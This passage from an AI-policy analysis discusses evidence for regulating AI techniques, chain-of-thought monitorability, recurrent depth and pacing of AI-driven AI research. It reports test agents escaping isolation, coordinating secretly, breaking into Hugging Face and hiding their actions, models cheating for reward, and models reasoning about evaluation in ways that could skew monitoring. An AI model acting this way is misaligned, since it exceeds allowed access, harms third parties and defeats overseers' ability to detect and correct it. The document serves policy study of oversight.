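The models may still have helped. People with a language model got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

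The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. Because so few people succeeded, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if language models had doubled the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 435 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one.

Other limits make it hard to apply the results to a real attacker:

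- The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those who had a model never showed it a picture of their work. A trained biologist might get much more out of it.
- They did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real project would be harder.
- They had eight weeks. Somebody with a year might turn a small head start into success.
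- The models date from mid-2025, and nobody had connected them to laboratory equipment. Developers have released much more capable models since.

Researchers testing a technique such as longer reasoning in this way would also need a group using the same model without it. Few people would pay for a trial of that size for every new technique, and developers might have moved on to others by the time it ended.

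An advantage of uplift trials is that outside researchers can run them, though the researchers probably need a developer's agreement to use a model with its safety filters off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund this trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Developers' disclosures

Developers know which techniques they use and what went wrong during training, often long before anyone else does. They are the main source of figures on how much AI research their own systems do. Their disclosures, if complete, can therefore be better evidence than an outside test.

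OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated or hid its misbehaviour. METR thought these disclosures were a good sign, because a company able to detect and report such problems would probably also detect more serious ones.

METR published this on 26 June 2026. The next day, a security tool at OpenAI flagged agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. Staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in.

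OpenAI did not necessarily mislead METR. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A company can't disclose what its managers don't know, so a legal duty to report incidents will work only if companies also keep proper records and pass warnings on.

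Developers can also limit what outsiders look at. After the break-in, OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings came earlier, so the public has to trust the account of them in OpenAI's own report.

Governments can also withhold details of the risks they are acting on. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said the letter that imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 gave no specific details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak behind the controls narrow.

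Researchers at Amazon had found the risk. *Fable's Return and Fallout* explains that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards to address it. The finding was therefore specific enough for Anthropic to act on within three weeks. But as long as the government kept its reasons secret, outsiders could not judge whether the problem justified shutting off both models.

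### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have been much worse. For a regulator worried about large cyber-attacks, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best recent example, even though it did some damage.

OpenAI had tried to keep the agents it was testing off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other, but they got around both restrictions. Some got stuck on the test and looked for answers on other companies' systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and many tried to hide what they had done, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

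The incident is stronger evidence than any laboratory test could provide that these agents could break into a real company. It was not misuse, but OpenAI warns that other people may deliberately use systems with similar abilities in attacks.

It is much weaker evidence against any one technique, because several may have contributed:

- OpenAI had trained the models by reward, and some had received rewards after cheating.
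- It had trained agents to work together, and it thinks they carried this habit over to situations where they were supposed to work alone.
- The agents most responsible were reasoning for an extremely long time.

The test was also part of the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. To find out how much each technique mattered, researchers would have to repeat the test many times, removing one technique at a time.

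OpenAI made one such comparison, but of safeguards. Running the model with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to break into other systems more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It had not been running that kind of monitoring on these tests.

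These findings support requiring developers to use safeguards and monitoring during internal tests. They give less support to restricting reward-based training, long reasoning, or cooperation between agents. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the monitoring might do worse on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also has an interest in an explanation that lets it keep using its techniques.

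METR wants companies to log all incidents of this kind and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. It has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With many comparable investigations, regulators could see whether the same technique kept appearing. But they would need to know how hard each company had looked, since a company with good monitoring will report more incidents than one with none.

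### How much a test is worth

The earlier calculation assumed a 5% chance that a technique was seriously harmful. Restricting the technique was the better choice whenever that chance was above 4%.

Suppose regulators now have a test that flags 80% of harmful techniques and 10% of harmless ones. These numbers are also invented. Out of 1,000 techniques, 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless. The test flags 40 of the harmful ones and 95 of the harmless ones, so the chance that a technique is harmful becomes:

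If the test flags it: 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

If it does not: 10 ÷ (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

Regulators should therefore restrict the techniques that the test flags and allow the rest. Most of the techniques they restrict will still be harmless, because harmless techniques are much more common than harmful ones.

The expected cost has two parts. Regulators restrict 13.5% of techniques at a cost of 4 units each, and they miss the 1% of techniques that are harmful but not flagged, at a cost of 100 units each:

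(0.135 × 4) + (0.01 × 100) = 0.54 + 1 = 1.54

Testing first leads to a loss of about 1.5 units, not counting the test, compared with 4 for always restricting and 5 for always waiting. It is the best choice as long as the test adds less than about 2.5 units and gives an answer before the harm occurs.

Regulators can also combine signals. If a second test of the same quality flags the technique too, the chance that it is harmful rises from 30% to about 77%. The increase is this large only if the two tests fail for different reasons. If both depend on the same information from the same developer, the second adds much less.

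### What happens if developers can influence the test

A developer could make a test less likely to flag its technique by giving testers a weaker version of the model, switching off some of its tools, or allowing too little time. It could also train the model on similar tasks until it behaved well on them. The model might also skew the results without the developer's help, since METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about how it was being evaluated.

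The next table shows what happens if the test catches fewer harmful techniques but still flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Harmful techniques flagged | Cost of testing first | Chance of harm if not flagged | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.54 | 1.2% | test first |
| 40% | 3.46 | 3.4% | test first |
| 20% | 4.42 | 4.5% | always restrict |

Testing is still worthwhile when the test catches only 40% of harmful techniques. If it catches less than about 29%, regulators would do better to ignore it and restrict every technique. For example, if it catches only 20%, a technique that passes still has more than a 4% chance of being harmful, which is too high to allow it.

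The worst case is when regulators don't know about the influence. They would think a technique that passed had a 1.2% chance of being harmful, when the real chance was nearly four times as high. This is a good reason to give regulators a legal right to test the same version of a model that the developer uses and to choose the tasks themselves.

Pressure to flag too many techniques does less damage in this example than pressure to flag too few. If competitors or very cautious officials caused the test to flag half of all harmless techniques, testing first would lead to a loss of about 3.1 units, still less than the loss from restricting everything.

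### Why a lack of recorded misuse can be weak evidence

Opponents of an early restriction may point out that nobody has misused the technique. The strength of this argument depends on how likely we would be to hear about misuse if the technique were harmful.

Suppose millions of people openly use a technique that has a 5% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, there is a 50% chance each year that somebody misuses it and investigators trace the harm to the technique. After a year without a recorded case, the chance that the technique is harmful falls to about 2.6%. That is below the 4% line, so regulators should now wait.

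For a new architecture that one company uses in secret, the figures might be very different. There might be a 50% chance that somebody misuses the model in a given year, a 50% chance that investigators find out, and a 20% chance that they trace the harm to the architecture:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

After a year without a recorded case of misuse, the chance that this technique is harmful is still about 4.8%. It would take about five such years to bring that chance below 4%.

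A technique may have no known misuse because it is new or few people use it, so there have been few opportunities to misuse it. If it is secret, investigators won't know to look for it. For Astra's reported recurrent depth, the chance of detecting misuse might be close to zero. A duty to disclose techniques to regulators would raise that chance, and the absence of known misuse would then be stronger evidence that none had occurred.

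The same problem affects evidence about how models behave. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models seem to misbehave much less often, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Researchers could test the monitoring by secretly planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many it catches. If it catches nearly all of them, a drop in recorded misbehaviour probably means that models are behaving better.

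## Should reasoning that humans cannot read be restricted?

People who oversee today's reasoning models often notice misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and recurrent depth may leave them less to read. Readable reasoning can also help a developer notice attempts to misuse a model.

### How recurrent depth works

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers. The first layer does arithmetic on these numbers and passes the results to the second layer, and so on. After the last layer, the model adds one word to the text and starts again at the first layer.

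A model with 100 layers gets 100 steps of processing for each word. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass. Developers introduced these notes to improve performance, and Astral Codex Ten calls it a coincidence that people could read them.

Recurrent depth adds steps without adding layers. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with a model that has only four layers. Normally the numbers would go through each layer once. With recurrence, they return to layer 2 after layer 3, and pass through those two layers three times in all:

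1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

Layers 1 and 4 contribute one step each, and the loop contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The model now does eight processing steps instead of four before it writes its first word.

Suppose a problem takes 24 steps to solve. The ordinary four-layer model needs six passes, so it writes five notes before its answer. The looped model needs three passes, so it writes two. Real problems don't divide this neatly, but the example shows why a model with recurrent depth can leave fewer notes for people to read, even if nobody has trained it to hide anything.

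A more radical design, called latent reasoning, would do without written reasoning. The model feeds the numbers from its last layer straight back into its first, where an ordinary model would write a word and read it. It could do this for thousands of passes. This is what people usually fear when they talk about "neuralese". A model with recurrent depth, by contrast, still has to write something after a limited number of loops.

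### What developers gain

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced a well-known version of recurrent depth in 2025. Their model needed no special training data, and they argue that it can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. The 3.5-billion-parameter model typically trained with about 32 loops but could use 64 effectively when answering questions.

Reusing layers is commercially attractive because it lets a smaller model perform like a larger one. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted the day after the news about Astra broke, quotes a comment citing a finding that running the same block of layers twice was worth about 1.38 times as many parameters. At that ratio, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like a standard one with 10 trillion (7.25 × 1.38 ≈ 10). However, the looped model would do extra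 computation on every word, so running costs would fall by less than model size.

Another loop lets a model apply its knowledge again but, unlike a new layer, gives it no room to store more. Each loop also uses computing power that the developer could have used for a longer chain of thought. According to the same analysis, researchers have used fewer loops as they have built larger models, and a looped model with 20 billion parameters, published in July 2026, uses only two. The evidence for this trend is a literature survey that the analysis's author asked an AI model to write, and no public experiment has tried many loops in a model the size of Astra. If the pattern holds for the largest models, developers will have little reason to build the deeply looped systems that people fear most, and a ban would prevent less harm than its supporters expect.

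### The dispute over Astra

The researchers now arguing about Astra used to agree about what developers should do. Some of them helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and elsewhere published that July. They thought that reading a model's reasoning was a valuable but fragile way to oversee it, and admitted that this would miss some misbehaviour. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper.

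The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (January 2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods give people as much insight into a model. The Forum is an industry group that OpenAI helped found. Its recommendation is not binding, and the brief says that other considerations may outweigh it.

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's new Astra model and would make it reveal less of its thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, did not know whether Astra would be much harder to monitor than earlier models, according to it-daily's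 *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, but he warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the amount of recurrence later.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Others told Kahn (2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

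Pachocki replied within hours that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also wrote that chains of thought were getting harder to monitor, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The longer document published with the model calls the decrease "substantial", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Three days after the release, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) argued that this kind of monitoring was gradually becoming less effective, and that countries would have to work together to enforce safety commitments.

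News reports have often mixed up what OpenAI has acknowledged with what other people have reported or inferred.

| Claim | Where it comes from | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source | Disputes the report, but Pachocki did not deny using recurrence |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | Its own claim, without published evidence |
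| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | Confirmed |
| It writes out its reasoning less often | OpenAI, in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* | Confirmed, but unintentional |
| Recurrence made it harder to monitor | Inference by outsiders | Pachocki blames causes other than architecture for the general trend |

Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, which would mean it does use looping. In the statement that other outlets quote, Pachocki mentions only depth.

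There is good evidence that Astra is harder to monitor, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. The evidence that recurrence is responsible is much weaker. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, though it thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly. Pachocki may be right that something else is responsible, but he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, a ban on recurrent depth would not have kept Astra's reasoning readable.

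His comparison with GPT-4 is also of limited use because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. If it was 120, as Astral Codex Ten supposes for the sake of argument, Astra could have between 60 and 240 steps of processing per word. And GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show whether Astra is deeper than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI found easier to monitor.

### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

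Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without an intermediate step that people can read. Writing a word in ordinary language resets the count. A model can therefore reason for hours in text and still have a low opaque serial depth.

Redwood Research has turned this into a standard that companies could apply to their own models. For an ordinary transformer, the depth is roughly:

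layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Here the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each word, and both logarithms are rounded up. Logarithms appear because a computer can add many pairs of numbers at once. Eight numbers take three rounds of addition (log₂ 8 = 3), and doubling the quantity adds only one round.

In a model with a width of 8,192 (2¹³) reading a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) words or parts of words, each layer adds (4 × 13) + 17 + 17 = 86 to the depth. The designs in this table are invented. Each looped model repeats its whole stack of layers, so its depth is the depth of one pass through the stack times the number of loops.

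| Design | Layers of processing before any text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 120 layers, no loop | 120 | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, used twice | 120 | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, used 4 times | 240 | 20,640 |
| 60 layers, used 32 times | 1,920 | 165,120 |
| 120 layers, 1,000 passes of latent reasoning | 120,000 | 10,320,000 |

Redwood found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Ordinary models have not become much deeper in recent years, so even doubling the depth by looping could equal years of normal growth. But the largest increase in the table comes from latent reasoning, which adds far more depth than any plausible amount of looping.

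A regulator could calculate this number from a model's design before training begins, whereas a behavioral test requires a finished model. But the number doesn't show whether the text a model writes is clear or honest, so a developer could make the text much harder to understand without changing the depth. The measure can also be misleading for particular designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, gets a high score because of long chains of trivial calculations, and Redwood considers this a flaw in its own definition.

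Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, once suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if it does no more than 100,000 operations in a row without using text. By his way of counting, which differs from Redwood's, GPT-3 did about 400 in one pass, so it could have looped 250 times and stayed within the limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, has asked specialists in the theory of computation, who told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to achieve much and that one in the hundreds is not a real limit. He seems to have been counting layers, in which case many ordinary models are already too deep.

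### Is looping any worse than adding layers?

The second row of the table is the best argument in OpenAI's defence. A model that uses 60 layers twice does as much hidden processing as a model with 120 separate layers, and developers added layers to their models for years without anyone objecting. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. Moving to a larger model would also increase hidden computation, and perhaps reduce the amount of written reasoning. The looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because having to reuse the same layers limits what it can compute.

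This argument seems right for two models of equal depth. It is less convincing about future models, because adding loops is much easier than adding layers. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train a new one, which is slow and expensive. With a looped model, the developer may be able to train cheaply with a few loops and then run it with many more. Geiping and colleagues' model could do something like this. Greenblatt describes the number of loops as a dial, and Pachocki's figure is consistent with a model that uses few loops now but could use many more later.

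It is not known whether Astra has such a dial. Some looped models get worse when they run with more loops than they used in training, and OpenAI may have trained Astra with only a few. If so, increasing the number would require more training and might bring little benefit. Greenblatt says he would be much less concerned in that case.

Some looped models could also continue hidden reasoning from one word to the next, while the words themselves were little more than filler. As a transformer writes, it stores some of its numbers for every earlier word and uses them later. In an ordinary model, results from the upper layers can get back to the lower layers only through the words the model writes. But these looped models store the results of their final loop where the first loop can read them at the next word. Counting only the loops within each word would therefore be misleading.

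So looping is no worse than adding layers if the developer fixes the number of loops, the model can't usefully exceed it, and nothing hidden carries over in this way. Outsiders can't currently check any of these conditions for Astra.

### What a ban would cover

Some researchers want to ban recurrent architectures altogether. The best reason to do it soon is that few products depend on them yet.

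But a law that simply banned recurrence would, oddly, forbid the eight-step version of the four-layer model while allowing an ordinary model with eight layers. It would also forbid 60 layers used twice but allow 240 layers used once, which do twice as much hidden processing. And it would miss other changes that increase depth. According to Redwood Research, a different design change gives Kimi K3 much more depth per layer than a standard transformer.

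A limit on opaque serial depth would treat equivalent designs equally. In the example above, a limit of 20,000 would allow both models with 120 layers of processing and forbid the one that uses 60 layers four times. But the limit would need frequent technical corrections, as the DeepSeek case shows, and there is little evidence for choosing 20,000 over 10,000 or 100,000.

A company could also design its models to stay just under the limit and then claim that they were safe. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* compares this to doping in sport. The World Anti-Doping Agency defines doping in general terms and uses numerical thresholds only as a practical way to detect it. The cyclist Lance Armstrong boasted that he had never failed a test, but regulators eventually caught him through his teammates' testimony. An AI law could similarly forbid developers to build models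 that reason at length in a form people can't read, and use depth as evidence of a violation. "At length" would still be vague, and a developer facing heavy penalties could fairly ask for a number.

The case for any of these bans is currently weak, because nobody has shown that recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor. The case for banning long latent reasoning in the most capable models is better. Such reasoning would involve far more hidden computation, and a law could forbid it without affecting the ordinary looped designs that are hard to tell apart from deeper models. This ban would also be less disruptive, assuming no leading product depends on latent reasoning yet.

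### The monitorability tax

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat the issue as a coordination problem. All developers might be better off if everyone kept to readable reasoning, but each may fear that a competitor will switch to a cheaper alternative. The "monitorability tax" is a developer's net loss from keeping its models monitorable, compared with what society gains. Delaney and colleagues argue that the size of this tax should determine which kind of coordination governments and companies need.

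For example, if a readable model costs 2% more to run than an unreadable one of the same quality, a public promise may be enough to keep companies using readable models. If it costs 50% more, a company that keeps its promise will lose customers, and only a law will make every company comply. A national law could then put that country's developers at a disadvantage abroad, so governments would want an international agreement. These percentages are invented. The real costs are hard to estimate, and the benefits to society are even harder.

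Giving up recurrent depth may put a developer at a fairly large disadvantage. If looping twice is worth 1.38 times as many parameters, a developer who refuses to do it needs a model 38% larger for the same performance, though the extra computation in each loop would offset part of that. TNW reports that OpenAI accepts a 20% compute overhead to monitor its own systems, but a company might accept that and still refuse to give up a better architecture.

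Voluntary coordination through the Frontier Model Forum's norm has not gone well. If the report about Astra is accurate, OpenAI, a Forum member, adopted recurrent depth within eight months of the norm. OpenAI could reply that all else was not equal, or that a model of limited depth still needs a chain of thought for long reasoning. Because the norm allows both replies, it gives competitors little assurance.

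Delaney and colleagues also recommend three steps that would make sense whatever the size of the tax. Developers should publish tests of monitorability, governments should prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers should look for ways to control models that no longer reason in text.

### Verified disclosure

Nine days after the news about Astra, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should tell the public:

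- They would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, and an outside organisation would verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally.
- They would share their evidence about how architecture and training affect monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let independent experts check it and do their own research.
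- They would publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability when they choose an architecture.

Companies will worry about giving away trade secrets. Redwood suggests that the outside organisation would not have to see a model's design, but could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false statements. A company could also express its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of some open-weight model, which would tell competitors fairly little. Interviews are weaker evidence than an inspection, but an employee who knew that the reported figure was false could report it.

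These reports would have settled much of the argument over Astra, because the public would have known whether it was deeper than GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood puts most weight on the greatest depth that a company uses in practice. For a regulator who wants to act early, the greatest depth that the model could use without much further training would be at least as important, because it would show whether the depth can be increased and by how much.

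Redwood addresses its proposal to companies, but a legislature could make the reports compulsory. This would burden developers much less than a ban. It would still be useful if Pachocki is right that the main causes lie elsewhere, because companies would also have to share what they know about training. Other disclosures look feasible too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends publishing four indicators: how natural a model's written reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the model's actual reasoning, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the reasoning helps them do so. Each indicator has been reported by at least one leading developer, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each leave out at least one.

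The European Union already has a way to collect this kind of information. A company that has signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. According to TNW, the report must cover the company's evaluations, its safety measures and any reports from external evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can judge the work. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

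Samples of inputs and outputs are least useful for models that reason in hidden steps, because those steps leave no text to sample. Reporting a model's opaque serial depth would fill part of that gap, and the AI Office would be an obvious body to receive the figure. But a report to the AI Office doesn't by itself inform the public or other governments, and companies that haven't signed the code don't have to follow it.

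### Reading the numbers instead of the words

Some researchers think it is a mistake to try to preserve written reasoning at all. Developers adopted the chain of thought because it made models more capable, so they will probably abandon it once something else works better. The chain of thought is also an incomplete record, because even an ordinary transformer does a great deal of computation between one word and the next, and no law can make it put all of that into text. These researchers would rather spend the effort on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model represent.

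If interpretability worked well enough, there would be little reason to restrict recurrent depth, because a monitor could read the model's internal numbers directly, whichever route they took through the layers. Similarly, OpenAI says its results for Astra show the importance of techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought.

However, the Frontier Model Forum judged in January that interpretability could not yet replace the monitoring of written reasoning, and Astral Codex Ten describes the field as still in its infancy. By reading the chains of thought of OpenAI's agents, investigators learned much about why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. If developers give up readable text before anyone can interpret the numbers that replace it, people may be unable to follow models' reasoning for years.

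Research on interpretability is therefore a good complement to disclosure but a risky substitute for it.

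## Should the use of AI to build its successor be slowed by law?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used their models to write code that filters training data or to make calculations run more efficiently on their chips. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without human intervention or understanding. Today's models can't do this, but Amodei thinks they may be able to soon.

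People who want to slow the use of AI to build its successor mostly fear losing control of the process. Researchers need time to find out what a new model can do and whether it follows instructions. If the model starts designing its successor on the day its training ends, they may not have enough time, and a flaw they miss could carry over into later models. They worry less about misuse, although faster progress also leaves less time to build safeguards before a model gains a dangerous ability.

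Some AI work already runs in a loop without people. In October 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos 5 model had designed unusually efficient quantum circuits. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds. This was not self-improvement, since a quantum circuit isn't an AI model, but a similar loop might work for any part of AI research where a program can score the results.

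### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

That share is hard to convert into a speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time, or larger, because people also use Claude for the work they lead themselves.

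In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was more than twofold.

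METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. If that is right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development vary a lot with the method (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026; Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

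| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's own index of test scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the test scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Test scores with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a company speeds up less than its employees do if they spend more time waiting for something else, such as a free computing cluster.

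METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

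Outsiders can't check most of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. His is a plausible reason not to publish the evidence, but it isn't a reason to keep it from a regulator.

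Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for automated research. METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration".

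Faster research does not have to lead to a runaway process. Cunningham and others concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a 10% improvement in AI helps researchers make another improvement of 6%, which leads to one of 3.6%, and so on. Each improvement is 0.6 times the one before, and however long this goes on, they add up to only:

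10% ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25%

If each improvement were 1.2 times the one before, the improvements would be 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on, and would keep growing without outside help. METR's finding fits either pattern, because a doubled pace doesn't show whether each improvement leads to a larger one.

### A ban or a waiting period

Supporters of slower development often call the idea "pacing", as in the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development goes, and slowing it when further acceleration would overwhelm society's institutions. He complains that nobody knows how to do this. Khanna and Amodei have proposed two very different rules.

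Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit recursive self-improvement, as well as any model that alters its own main goals or its containment and shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside each leading company would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or logging would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC.

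According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei would let AI-assisted research continue, but for 60 to 90 days nobody could use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this delay substantially. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt.

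| | What it would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's bill | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own controls | Until safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| Amodei's proposal | Using a much more capable new model to improve later models | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Anthropic's own rule | Anthropic's use of a new frontier model for capability research | 14 days |

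The effect of Khanna's ban depends heavily on how the bill defines recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams describes the ban's target as AI that can improve itself "without human input". If the ban covers only that, it would restrict little today because no company can build such AI yet. A company could also avoid the ban by having an employee approve each step without understanding it. If the ban covered any use of AI to improve AI, it would outlaw the way AI companies now work. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems.

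A waiting period avoids part of this problem because regulators wouldn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough. They would only have to decide whether the model is new and much more capable, and whether someone is using it to improve later models.

### How much time a waiting period adds

The numbers in this example are invented. A successor needs 180 units of work. The old model does 1 unit a day and the new model does 1.5. Without a waiting period, the new model does everything in 180 ÷ 1.5 = 120 days. With a 60-day wait, the old model does the first 60 units, and the new one then does the remaining 120 in 80 days:

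60 + (120 ÷ 1.5) = 140 days

The table also shows what happens if the new model does 3 units a day.

| Waiting period | Development time if the new model does 1.5 units a day | Development time if it does 3 units a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 60 days |
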